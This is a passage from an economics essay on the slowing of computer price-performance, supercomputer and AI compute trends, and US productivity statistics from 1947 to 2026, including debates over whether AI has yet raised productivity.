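This ended around 2004 because voltage could not keep falling. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when switched off. With voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor uses about as much power as before, and doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Chip makers therefore stopped raising the clock speed, which is the number of cycles a processor completes each second.

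The typical machine in Nordhaus's data for 2000 to 2006 ran at 1.8 billion cycles a second, and clock speeds had recently been rising 32 percent a year. In 2022, the main processors in Frontier, the world's fastest listed supercomputer, ran at 2 billion, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). At the earlier growth rate, clock speeds would have reached about 350 billion by then. Frontier got its speed from 8.7 million processor cores working at once.

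Adding cores speeds up only work that can be divided among them. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) compared benchmarks that time a single task with benchmarks that count how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. Single-task performance improved more slowly after about 2005, but the number of tasks completed in a given time kept growing at its old pace until about 2015.

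They then extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 by matching chips to their prices. The table shows the yearly rise in performance per dollar for central processing units (CPUs), which run most software, and for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Integer tests use whole numbers, and floating-point tests use the decimal arithmetic common in science. The last row shows the rise implied by the official price index they used.

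| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, many tasks, integer | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| CPU, many tasks, floating-point | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| CPU, single task, integer | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| CPU, single task, floating-point | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| GPU (from 2006) | – | 39% | 21% |
| Official index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The growth rates printed in Coyle and Hampton's paper are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's because they are calculated with different logarithms. Coyle and Hampton use base 10, so a printed rate of about 9 percent a year means ordinary growth of 23 percent. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, in which the same growth is 21 percent. Comparing the printed rates directly makes the slowdown look more than twice as severe as it was.

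The slowdown was severe, although the 3 percent average for 2015 to 2022 is partly due to one unusual series, single-task floating-point performance, which became more expensive. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the price of suitable chips, and that pandemic shortages raised it further. Without that series, the average is 9 percent. The tests also cover mostly high-end servers rather than laptops or phones, but every CPU series in the table slows in both later periods. The paper emphasises the slowdown after 2015, although its estimates also show average growth falling by more than half after 2005.

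In the 2017 revision of his singularity paper, Nordhaus accepted that improvement in chips might have slowed, but thought that cloud computing, clusters of machines and better software had made up for it in many uses. Cloud prices give that view only limited support. Coyle and Hampton tracked the performance-adjusted price that Amazon charged British customers to rent computing. It fell fastest around late 2013, when competition increased, and more slowly after the mid-2010s.

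Manufacturing costs are another obstacle. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a new chip factory doubles every three years, or rises 26 percent a year. If each new factory processes the same area of silicon as the last and construction is the main expense, cost per transistor still falls 11 percent a year as long as density doubles every two years. If density takes three years to double, cost per transistor stops falling, and if it takes longer, the cost rises. Smaller transistors would still improve chips in those cases, but would not by themselves make computing cheaper.

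### The dispute over official chip prices

Economists need to know how fast chip prices fall to measure real output, because a government that underestimates the fall will also underestimate growth in production. Official figures have shown much slower declines than direct tests of performance. The US government's price index for computers implies that a dollar bought 19 percent more computer each year from 1990 to 2004. Nordhaus's measure gives 78 percent a year for 1990 to 2002, and an academic study of personal computers gives 47 percent for 1989 to 1999.

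Part of the gap arises because the price of a computer covers more than computation. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The rest paid for parts such as the disk drive, the case and the software, which were not improving as quickly. Nordhaus estimated how much this could matter by assuming that computation made up all of a 1965 computer but only a quarter of a 2005 one. Removing the other parts changed the yearly price decline from 45 to 48 percent, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

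The dispute over the prices of chips themselves is mainly about the period after 2000. The official index for microprocessors followed the price of each model over time. That works if manufacturers cut the price of old models when better ones appear. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the method began to fail when Intel largely stopped making such cuts. Suppose a chip sells for $300 and a new one, 40 percent faster, comes out at the same price. If the old chip still costs $300, an index that tracks each model records no change, but buyers of the new chip pay 29 percent less for each calculation. On this view, the official index nearly stopped falling largely because it no longer captured such declines.

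More recent work by Byrne and other colleagues, which Coyle and Hampton summarise, counts the transistors the industry ships. It shows a smaller boom in chip output in the 1990s than the official figures, and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s. Both corrections make the bend in the official series less sharp. Byrne has also estimated that about 80 percent of American electronics production is measured with price indexes whose quality adjustments have little or no research behind them.

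Coyle and Hampton's own comparison is less useful here than it looks. Judging by its title, the official series they chose covers "other" semiconductor devices, including parts such as wafers and heat sinks, so it may be a poor guide to processors. The wider official index for semiconductors fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's cost of computing between 1990 and 2004. Coyle and Hampton's performance tests are better evidence. They also show a slowdown, so bad price data did not create the change after 2005, though they probably exaggerated it.

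### Graphics chips and the chips behind AI

GPUs were originally made for video games. They suit AI because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a GPU's many small processors can do at the same time. Coyle and Hampton used 470 observations of GPU prices and speeds from Epoch AI. Performance per dollar rose 39 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, with a 95 percent range of 12 to 30 percent for the later period. GPUs have improved much faster than CPUs, but their improvement has slowed too, and the time their performance per dollar takes to double has risen from about two years to nearly four.

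These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. AI developers have also saved money by using shorter, less precise numbers, which let the same chip do more calculations each second. Coyle and Hampton report similar trends in price-performance at different precisions, though each switch to a lower precision can still give a one-time jump.

The effect of GPUs on the overall rate depends on their share of the world's computing, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. If GPUs made up 5 percent of computing by 2022, overall price-performance rose 4 percent a year after 2015. If they made up 50 percent, it rose 21 percent a year, slightly faster than for GPUs alone, because moving work from expensive chips to cheaper ones also lowers the average cost. Weights based on the largest supercomputers gave 15 percent. All three rates are well below the average of 57 percent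 a year for CPUs from 2000 to 2005.

Up to 2022, the GPU had kept part of computing improving at about 20 percent a year while the rest nearly stalled. A change of chip could in principle do more and start a new era of faster growth, as electronics did in the 1940s.

### A forecast for 10^18 operations a second

In his 2015 paper on the singularity, Nordhaus used 10^18 operations a second as an estimate of the human brain's capacity. The speed of the top supercomputer had been growing 82 percent a year, and he projected that it would reach the brain's level by 2017.

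The starting speed appears to have been ten times too high. The paper used about 340 petaflops, where one petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second. But TOP500 (2015), the twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, put China's Tianhe-2 in first place that June with 33.86. The time needed from there is

ln(1,000 / 33.86) / ln(1.82) ≈ 5.7 years

which gives early 2021. The 2017 revision corrected the speed to 93 petaflops for 2016, but still gave 2017 as the arrival date. With its own numbers the answer should have been 2020.

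| Starting point | Starting speed (petaflops) | Growth assumed | Reaches 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | 0.28 | 87% | late 2019 |
| June 2015, speed in Nordhaus's paper | 340 | 82% | early 2017 |
| June 2015, speed in the list | 33.86 | 82% | early 2021 |
| Mid-2016, Nordhaus's revision | 93 | 82% | mid-2020 |

The first row uses the speed and growth rate in Nordhaus's 2007 study. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the mark in May 2022, at 1,102 petaflops. The corrected 2015 forecast was off by a little over a year, and the 2006 forecast by only two and a half years. Growth from June 2015 to June 2022 was about 64 percent a year instead of 82 percent.

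The TOP500 list showed early signs of a slowdown. In June 2015, Tianhe-2 ranked first for the fifth time in a row, so the record had not changed for two years. In the next edition, TOP500 reported that the combined speed of all 500 machines had grown 36 percent in a year, from 309 to 420 petaflops, and noted that this was slower than the long-term trend.

The official date may also be too late. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reports that, by many accounts, China already had two machines of this class, one of which had been running for more than a year. Their operators had not submitted them to the list. If those accounts are right, the first machine was running by about spring 2021, very close to the corrected forecast.

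A computer's measured speed also depends on the type of calculation. The main ranking uses a test called Linpack, which solves a large set of equations with high-precision numbers. In a second test that mixes high and low precision, as AI programs often do, Frontier reached 6,860 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). By that standard, a machine with less than a sixth of Frontier's power would have been enough. Nordhaus pointed out that speed supplies only what he called the raw material, and we can't use it to determine when a machine can think like a person.

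### Faster chips and bigger budgets

A supercomputer can get faster because its chips improve or because someone buys more of them. From 2015 to 2022, the top machine's speed grew 64 percent a year, while GPU price-performance grew about 21 percent a year. Dividing 1.64 by 1.21 leaves about 36 percent annual growth, or more than eightfold over the seven years, that price-performance doesn't explain. Larger budgets are the obvious candidate, though the estimate is rough because the two tests use different numerical precisions.

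Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. No measure of price-performance has grown nearly that fast. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chips give 21 percent more computing per dollar each year, other factors must account for about 3.7-fold growth a year. Developers have made up the difference by buying more chips, running them for longer and using less precise arithmetic.

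A chart of training compute therefore rises far more steeply than the underlying hardware improves, because a few companies decided to spend much more on training. That spending can produce better models even if the cost of computing falls no faster than before. The models' abilities need separate measures. During the same years, growth in GPU computing per dollar slowed.

Spending can't multiply like this for long. If a training run costs $100 million and the cost triples every year, it will reach $5.9 trillion after ten years. Once budgets and running times stop growing, training compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper or better suited to the work. At the rate GPUs improved from 2015 to 2022, training compute would take nearly four years to double, compared with about six months during the boom.

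## American productivity statistics since 1947

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured output per hour in the United States since the first quarter of 1947, so its record covers nearly the whole history of electronic computers. Computing power per dollar grew by tens of percent a year for most of that time, but productivity growth clearly rose only once, for about ten years, and then fell back.

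The table covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and non-profit organisations. It divides labour productivity growth into the contributions of capital per hour worked, workers' skills and experience, and TFP. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year | From TFP | From capital per hour | From skills and experience |
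|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1960 | 2.8% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–1973 | 3.0% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–1981 | 1.1% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–1997 | 1.7% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–2018 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

U.S. output per hour would double in about 23 years at its 1960 to 1973 growth rate, but would take 50 years at its 2005 to 2018 rate. Slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for all of the first slowdown, after 1973. Firms kept giving workers more equipment, but the economy stopped getting better at turning inputs into output. The jump in oil prices in late 1973 is an obvious possible cause, though statistical tests for a change in trend date the slowdown in Canada, France and Japan to between 1969 and 1972.

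### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By then American companies had spent billions of dollars on information technology, but productivity was still growing at little more than half its pre-1973 pace.

Oliner and Sichel (1994) answered that the puzzle was "more apparent than real", because computers were still a small part of the capital stock. In growth accounting, a type of capital contributes its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. If computers earn 0.5 percent of national income and the stock of them grows 25 percent a year, they add about 0.1 percentage points to growth, which is too little to detect in such noisy data. If their share rises to 1.5 percent and their growth rate to 35 percent, they add about half a percentage point, which is large enough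 to notice.

Something like that happened next. Business spending on computers, adjusted for inflation, more than quadrupled in the second half of the 1990s.

### The revival of 1995 to 2004

Productivity growth rose from 0.7 percent in 1994 to 3.8 percent in 1999. Information technology contributed both through firms that bought computers and software, which gave each worker more capital, and through firms that made computers and chips, which got far more output from the same inputs. The second effect counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP). *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) and *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) both concluded that information technology was central to the revival of the late 1990s.

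At the time there were good reasons to think that faster growth would last. It had a known cause, and TFP had risen along with investment, so investment alone didn't explain it. It also continued after technology shares collapsed in 2000, investment in information technology fell sharply, and a recession followed in 2001. Productivity grew 2.7 percent that year and 4.3 percent the next. The rise of 1.6 percentage points between the periods in the table would exceed two standard errors within about four years, if the analyst knew the starting date. Formal tests that had to search for the date gave conflicting results on whether a break had occurred, even with data up to 2007.

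Jorgenson and colleagues projected that private productivity would grow about 2.4 percent a year over the following decade. In the nonfarm business sector it grew about 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2016, which left output per hour roughly 10 percent lower than the projection implied. In a paper published the same year as the projection, Oliner and colleagues, including Jorgenson's coauthor Kevin Stiroh, were warier. They found that information technology had contributed less after 2000, and that companies under pressure to restore their profits had raised productivity by restructuring and cutting costs. They correctly judged that this was unlikely to support strong growth in the future.

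The revival was therefore a long and valuable spurt. Eight years of growth at 3.3 percent a year instead of 1.7 left output per hour about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The economy kept that gain, but the faster growth didn't last. An investment boom adds to productivity growth only while capital per hour worked keeps rising quickly, and a company can cut the same costs only once.

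### Hansen's test and Fernald's date

Hansen's 2001 test shows how a well-dated break can still mislead. Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity* describes the data, which are monthly growth rates of output per hour in the manufacturing of durable goods, such as machinery, cars and computers, from March 1947 to April 2001. Hansen modelled each month's growth as depending on the previous month's, then tested whether that relationship or the size of the random errors had changed at an unknown date. He found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of others in the 1960s and early 1980s.

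Monthly data help date a change in trend, but they can't show how long the new trend will last. Brookings' *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* reports that productivity growth in the durable-goods sector, which makes computers, fell by half between 1995–2004 and 2005–2015. Even with two decades of data, that fall narrowly missed the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. Its p-value was 0.053, which is the probability of a difference at least as large if the true average hadn't changed.

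In *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2012), John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the economy-wide revival ended after the early to mid-2000s, when growth in both labour productivity and TFP slowed. The recession began in December 2007, so it could not have caused the slowdown. The annual figures fit this timing, with productivity growth falling from 2.9 percent in 2004 to 2.2 percent in 2005 and 1.1 percent in 2006.

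The 2014 version of Fernald's paper used industry and state data to rule out the bubble in housing and finance as another possible cause of the slowdown. The slowdown was in industries that made information technology or used a lot of it, the same ones behind the revival. Fernald concluded that growth had returned to about its 1973–1995 pace after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. The slowdown also came at about the time processors stopped getting faster, around 2004, but the timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other.

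Layoffs also distorted the productivity figures. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) describes research by Robert Gordon and Hassan Sayed estimating productivity growth if employers had not dismissed so many workers in 2009. Growth would have been −0.8 percent in 2008–09 instead of the measured 3.2 percent, and 1.7 percent a year in 2010–16 instead of 0.9. By this estimate, the layoffs raised measured growth during the recession and lowered it in the following years. The corrected 1.7 percent matches the table's figure for 1981 to 1997, which supports Fernald's view that growth had returned to normal.

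### Growth by constant amounts

All these comparisons assume that normal growth is a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP instead rises by a constant amount each year. If an index of TFP starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows 1 percent in the first year, 0.67 percent after 50 years and 0.5 percent after 100. An economist who expects a constant percentage would see a long slowdown in innovation, even though inventors would be adding the same amount each year. This is the case in the feedback law where e is −1, and a higher level of technology does not speed up further progress.

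Philippon tested this model on British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data since 1890, according to NYU Stern, where he teaches. The yearly gains did not tend to rise with the level of TFP, but they jumped three times, around 1650, 1830 and 1930 in the 2023 version of his paper. The first two jumps are within fifty years of the breaks that Bouscasse and colleagues found in English productivity, at 1600 and 1810. A hockey stick is still possible in this model, but only if the yearly gain itself jumps.

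In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) strengthen the evidence that American total factor productivity (TFP) grows by constant amounts. They find that the best prediction of the next gain does not depend on the current level of TFP. Their statistical comparison favours the constant-amount model even if the analyst initially considers it unlikely, and professional forecasts also fit it better.

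The result is disputed. A participant in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a reanalysis in which exponential growth fits longer records better than growth by constant amounts. According to the reanalysis, constant amounts fit recent data better mostly because of assumptions about random errors, such as whether a bad year lowers productivity permanently.

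The official figures in the first table don't fit a straight line very well either. If TFP is set at 100 in 1948, those growth rates take it to about 158 in 1973 and 213 in 2018, a gain of about 2.3 points a year in the first period and 1.2 in the second. The slowdown after 1973 is milder when growth is measured in points, because the yearly gain fell by about half while the percentage rate fell by almost two thirds. Philippon's estimates use other series, so this comparison tests how far his result applies to the official figures but doesn't refute it.

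Whether growth in the 2020s counts as a break depends heavily on whether TFP is assumed to grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. TFP rose by an average of 1.6 index points a year from 1948 to 2018. The same gain would be only about 0.8 percent of the 2018 level, while growth averaged 1.1 percent over the period. Better technology also leads firms to add capital, so if capital earns a third of income, each percentage point of TFP growth eventually brings about 1.5 points of labour productivity growth. If TFP grows by a fixed amount, normal labour productivity growth today would therefore be about half a percentage point lower than the average since 1947, and growth equal to that average would already be a modest acceleration.

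### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, just as the revival was ending. Its economic argument, as FAI reconstructs it, was that accelerating technical improvement drives productivity, which drives income. Income growth should therefore have accelerated too. The book gave no growth rate for the American economy that anyone could check. It repeated the World Bank's high forecasts for the world, which owed much to China and India catching up with richer countries.

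The forecast of accelerating growth was wrong for at least the first 13 years. Labour productivity growth fell from 3.3 percent a year to 1.4 percent. If it had stayed at 3.3 percent, output per hour in 2018 would have been 27 percent higher than it was.

Kurzweil had been more specific in the 2001 essay, where he forecast growth above 3.5 percent a year and short, shallow recessions. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. FAI notes that later reprints of the essay leave out the paragraph with the growth forecast. In his later defence, Kurzweil argued that GDP misses most of the value of free digital products. That may be right, but it differs from his original claim.

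### The third quarter of 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported more ordinary growth of 2.1 percent over the year. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised the quarterly figure to 4.9 percent and the yearly one to 2.4 percent. The new quarterly rate was the highest since the third quarter of 2020.

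Almost all of the revision came from output. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026), a Reuters report, links it to an upgrade of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. An annualised rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it magnifies small corrections about fourfold. Statisticians raised growth in output per hour within the quarter from 0.9 to 1.2 percent, which raised the annualised rate from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. This increase of 1.3 points is larger than a modest break in the growth trend.

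| Measure of labour productivity growth | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business, quarter, annualised | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Nonfarm business, over the year | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Manufacturing, quarter, annualised | 0.3% | −0.5% |

The revised figures also imply that productivity growth averaged only about 1.6 percent in the other three quarters, so the year's good result depended on one strong quarter. The choice of sector matters just as much, because productivity in nonfinancial corporations grew 8.9 percent in that same strong quarter.

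Earlier in the year, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* described a productivity revival, based on growth over the previous year and a smoothed trend. By August, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put annualised labour productivity growth in the business sector at 0.1 percent for the first quarter and 1.2 percent for the second. Third-quarter growth was then near 5 percent. Anyone who gave each release a lot of weight would have changed their mind twice in nine months.

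A longer average is more informative. Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since the fourth quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019. That 0.8-point increase is close to a modest break, but the current rate is almost the same as the average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent. Given how much growth has varied from year to year over the past few decades, the difference between the two cycles is only a little over one standard error.

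The second baseline is fairer for judging a claim of hockey-stick growth, because the previous cycle was among the slowest on record and growth could exceed it just by returning to normal. Philippon's argument weakens the case for this baseline, since it implies that normal growth today is well below 2.2 percent.

### What caused the recent rise

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a San Francisco Fed analysis, gives the most direct breakdown. It covers the business sector and adjusts TFP for utilisation, which is how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. The last row of the table is the remainder, which combines capital, utilisation and workers' skills.

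| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounted for only about a fifth of the increase. Capital and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. During the 1990s revival, TFP growth was almost three times as high as it is now.

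The latest TFP readings are weaker still. In the four quarters to mid-2026, ordinary TFP grew 1.1 percent, but the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted measure fell 0.4 percent because utilisation rose quickly. It is unlikely that technology got worse. The adjusted measure is a residual, so it includes any errors in output, hours, capital or utilisation, and one year of it is no more reliable than one quarter of productivity data.

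Official annual TFP, which has no such adjustment, looks slightly better. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, a summary of the 2025 figures, reports growth of 1.0 percent a year since 2019, compared with 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. But annual growth slowed from 3.5 percent in 2021 to 0.8 percent in 2025, while investment in AI was booming.

#### Is this 1996 again?

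The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) treats the gap between the labour productivity and TFP measures as somewhat encouraging. Its regime-switching model assumes that the economy alternates between periods of high and low average growth, and estimates the probability of each. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the probability of a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on TFP.

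Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from mid-1996, as it has done since 2022. With data only up to 1997, the model showed both probabilities rising, and labour productivity gave the more hopeful signal, but neither was conclusive even though the boom was already under way. This test overstates how well the model would have done at the time, because it used revised data that nobody had in 1997.

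Weak TFP today doesn't rule out a boom. But the comparison starts from a known boom and finds that the present resembles it. It would be stronger evidence if it also included the times when labour productivity grew faster than TFP and no boom followed.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects the comparison between recent productivity growth and the boom of the late 1990s. Between 1995 and 2000, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent, and hours worked also grew. In the 2020s, output has grown at its earlier pace while firms have added far fewer hours, which looks more like the recovery after 2009. CSIS describes hours as falling, while the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show them up 0.2 percent over the year. The argument still holds, because output grew only 2.6 percent.

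#### Hoarded workers

CSIS's explanation is that companies kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return, and later let the surplus shrink. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had hoarded the most workers. CSIS also tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on hours or which became more productive, and hoarding remained a strong predictor when the regression also included AI exposure.

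This is good evidence that AI was not raising productivity across whole industries by 2024, when the detailed data end. Firms have adopted AI quickly since then, so the result may already be out of date. The hoarding explanation also has a problem, because surplus staff should have made productivity unusually low in 2022. Instead, annual growth of 5.5, 2.0 and −1.6 percent in 2020, 2021 and 2022 left productivity about 1 percent above the previous cycle's trend. The economy had no obvious shortfall to make up, although other gains may have hidden one.

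CSIS finds that growth in capital slowed, while Li counts capital among the main causes. Both can be right, because capital per hour rises when firms buy more machines and also when they stop hiring. CSIS estimates that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year. If capital earns a third of income, that slowdown alone adds about 0.4 points to labour productivity growth, even with no extra machines. Part of the apparent investment boom in the accounts may therefore reflect slow hiring.

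Fatás and Mihov (2026), in *The Mechanics of Recoveries*, find that American labour productivity has grown 4.3 percent a year in post-war recoveries and 1.7 percent once an expansion matures. Most of the early surge comes from more intensive use of workers and equipment. After adjusting for this, total factor productivity (TFP) grows no faster in recoveries than in mature expansions. Recoveries last at most seven quarters, so the one from the pandemic recession should have ended by early 2022. Labour productivity has grown 2.5 percent a year since 2023, about 0.8 points above the norm for a mature expansion. This growth came too late to be part of the recovery, so something besides an ordinary rebound has contributed to it.

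#### How much to credit to AI

Estimates of AI's own contribution are small. In an interview for *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, the economist Jason Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Furman is optimistic and expects growth to rise from about 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent, though not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Ilian Mihov told the same reporter that none of the gains of 2024 and 2025 had come from total factor productivity (TFP).

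In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board similarly judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, and they note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists two other possible causes, the spread of working from home and a higher rate of new business formation since the pandemic, but says economists dispute how much remote work has helped.

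Studies of particular industries and uses of AI give more favourable results than the national total, though not consistently. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30 percent in two uses of AI but no meaningful relationship across the economy. American national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but an alternative model qualifies this result. Li finds that, of the four industries that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services has clearly raised its contribution to growth.

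Large productivity gains in a few tasks can add almost nothing to total productivity. The same arithmetic explains the Solow paradox. If AI raises productivity by 30 percent in work that makes up 1 percent of the economy, total productivity gets a one-time gain of about 0.3 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.1 percentage points a year.

According to CSIS, the Congressional Budget Office added an AI effect to its productivity forecast for the first time in February 2026. If productivity growth stays 0.1 percentage points above or below the forecast, federal borrowing changes by about $300 billion over ten years. CSIS estimates that borrowing would rise by $2.2 trillion if the whole labour-driven part of the recent rise in productivity growth proved temporary.

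### Manufacturing, Britain and the euro area

American manufacturing, where Hansen found the break of the 1990s, shows no sign of another. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing output per hour has grown 0.3 percent a year since late 2019 and grew 0.1 percent a year in the previous business cycle, compared with an average of 2.0 percent since 1987. The Bureau measures output differently in manufacturing than in the wider business sector, so the levels aren't strictly comparable, but a near-standstill of almost two decades is too large for the difference in method to explain.

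In Britain, output per hour grew about 2 percent a year in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis and has grown roughly half a percent a year since. This slowdown is also a structural break, about as large as the American revival and longer-lasting. In the euro area, Philippon finds that TFP has slowed since the late 1990s, even by the less demanding standard of constant absolute gains each year.

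Companies in the United States and continental Europe could buy the same computers at much the same prices. In the mid-1990s, productivity growth sped up in the United States but slowed in much of continental Europe, so cheap computing was not enough by itself to produce even a temporary acceleration.

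## Gains that arrive late or go unmeasured

Two replies to weak productivity figures are common. One is that a new technology takes years to raise productivity because firms first have to reorganise around it. The other is that the gains already exist but official output figures omit them. Measured growth will eventually rise if the first reply is right, but if the second is right it may never rise, however fast technology improves.

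### Factory electrification

The electric motor is the best-known example of a delayed gain. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings.

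In a 1990 paper, the economic historian Paul David compared the dynamo with the computer. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920. Manufacturing TFP grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David linked about half of that acceleration to electric motors. Adoption was slow partly because the old steam-driven factories still worked, so their owners had little reason to scrap them.

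Electrification shows that productivity growth can accelerate sharply after decades of disappointing figures. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people chose the example knowing how it ended. Computers also took a long time to raise productivity growth, and the faster growth lasted about a decade.

### How the J-curve works

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain the delay as an accounting problem. Staff who retrain or redesign their work are building something valuable, but statisticians don't record it as output. When it later helps produce ordinary goods, they don't record it as an input either. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. On a chart, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like a letter J.

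Suppose a firm of ten people works 20,000 hours a year and sells services worth $50 an hour. In years 1 and 2, they spend a tenth of their time reorganising the firm around new software. From year 3, they spend all their time serving customers again, and the new routines raise output by 5 percent.

| Year | Measured output | Measured output per hour | Output including time spent reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|
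| 0 | $1,000,000 | $50.00 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $900,000 | $45.00 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $900,000 | $45.00 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | $1,050,000 | $52.50 | $1,050,000 |
| 4 | $1,050,000 | $52.50 | $1,050,000 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent, stays down for a year and then jumps 16.7 percent. Two thirds of the jump comes from staff returning to their usual work. The rest, $50,000 a year, is the return on the $200,000 of staff time spent on the new routines. An accountant who treated those routines as capital would credit the gain to that capital and find no TFP growth in any year. Measured growth returns to zero after year 3, so the gain is a one-time increase.

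For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a simple correction:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here η is hidden investment as a share of true output. If η is 5 percent and measured TFP growth is 0.5 percent, while hidden investment grows 12 percent and capital grows 2 percent, then true TFP growth is about 1 percent. If growth in hidden investment slows to 2 percent, matching capital, the error almost vanishes, even though firms are still investing. The statistics therefore understate growth most when reorganisation is speeding up.

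### Hidden investment in software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its training, routines and know-how. Across American listed firms, each dollar of research and development was associated with roughly two dollars of market value, which implies about one dollar of hidden assets.

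They lacked similar data for software and computers, so they assumed ten dollars of market value for each dollar invested, based on earlier research that had found about $12 with a wide margin of error. Under this assumption, software alone put true TFP 12.4 percent above the measured level at the start of 2017. Hardware added about 3 percent, and research and development made almost no difference because spending on it had been steady. The published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), puts the combined gap for hardware and software at 15.9 percent by the end of 2017.

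The correction depends heavily on the multiplier because it is roughly proportional to the hidden assets. Using research's multiplier of 2 for software would cut software's correction from 12.4 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. A firm's market value can also exceed its recorded assets because of monopoly profits or a stock market bubble rather than hidden capital.

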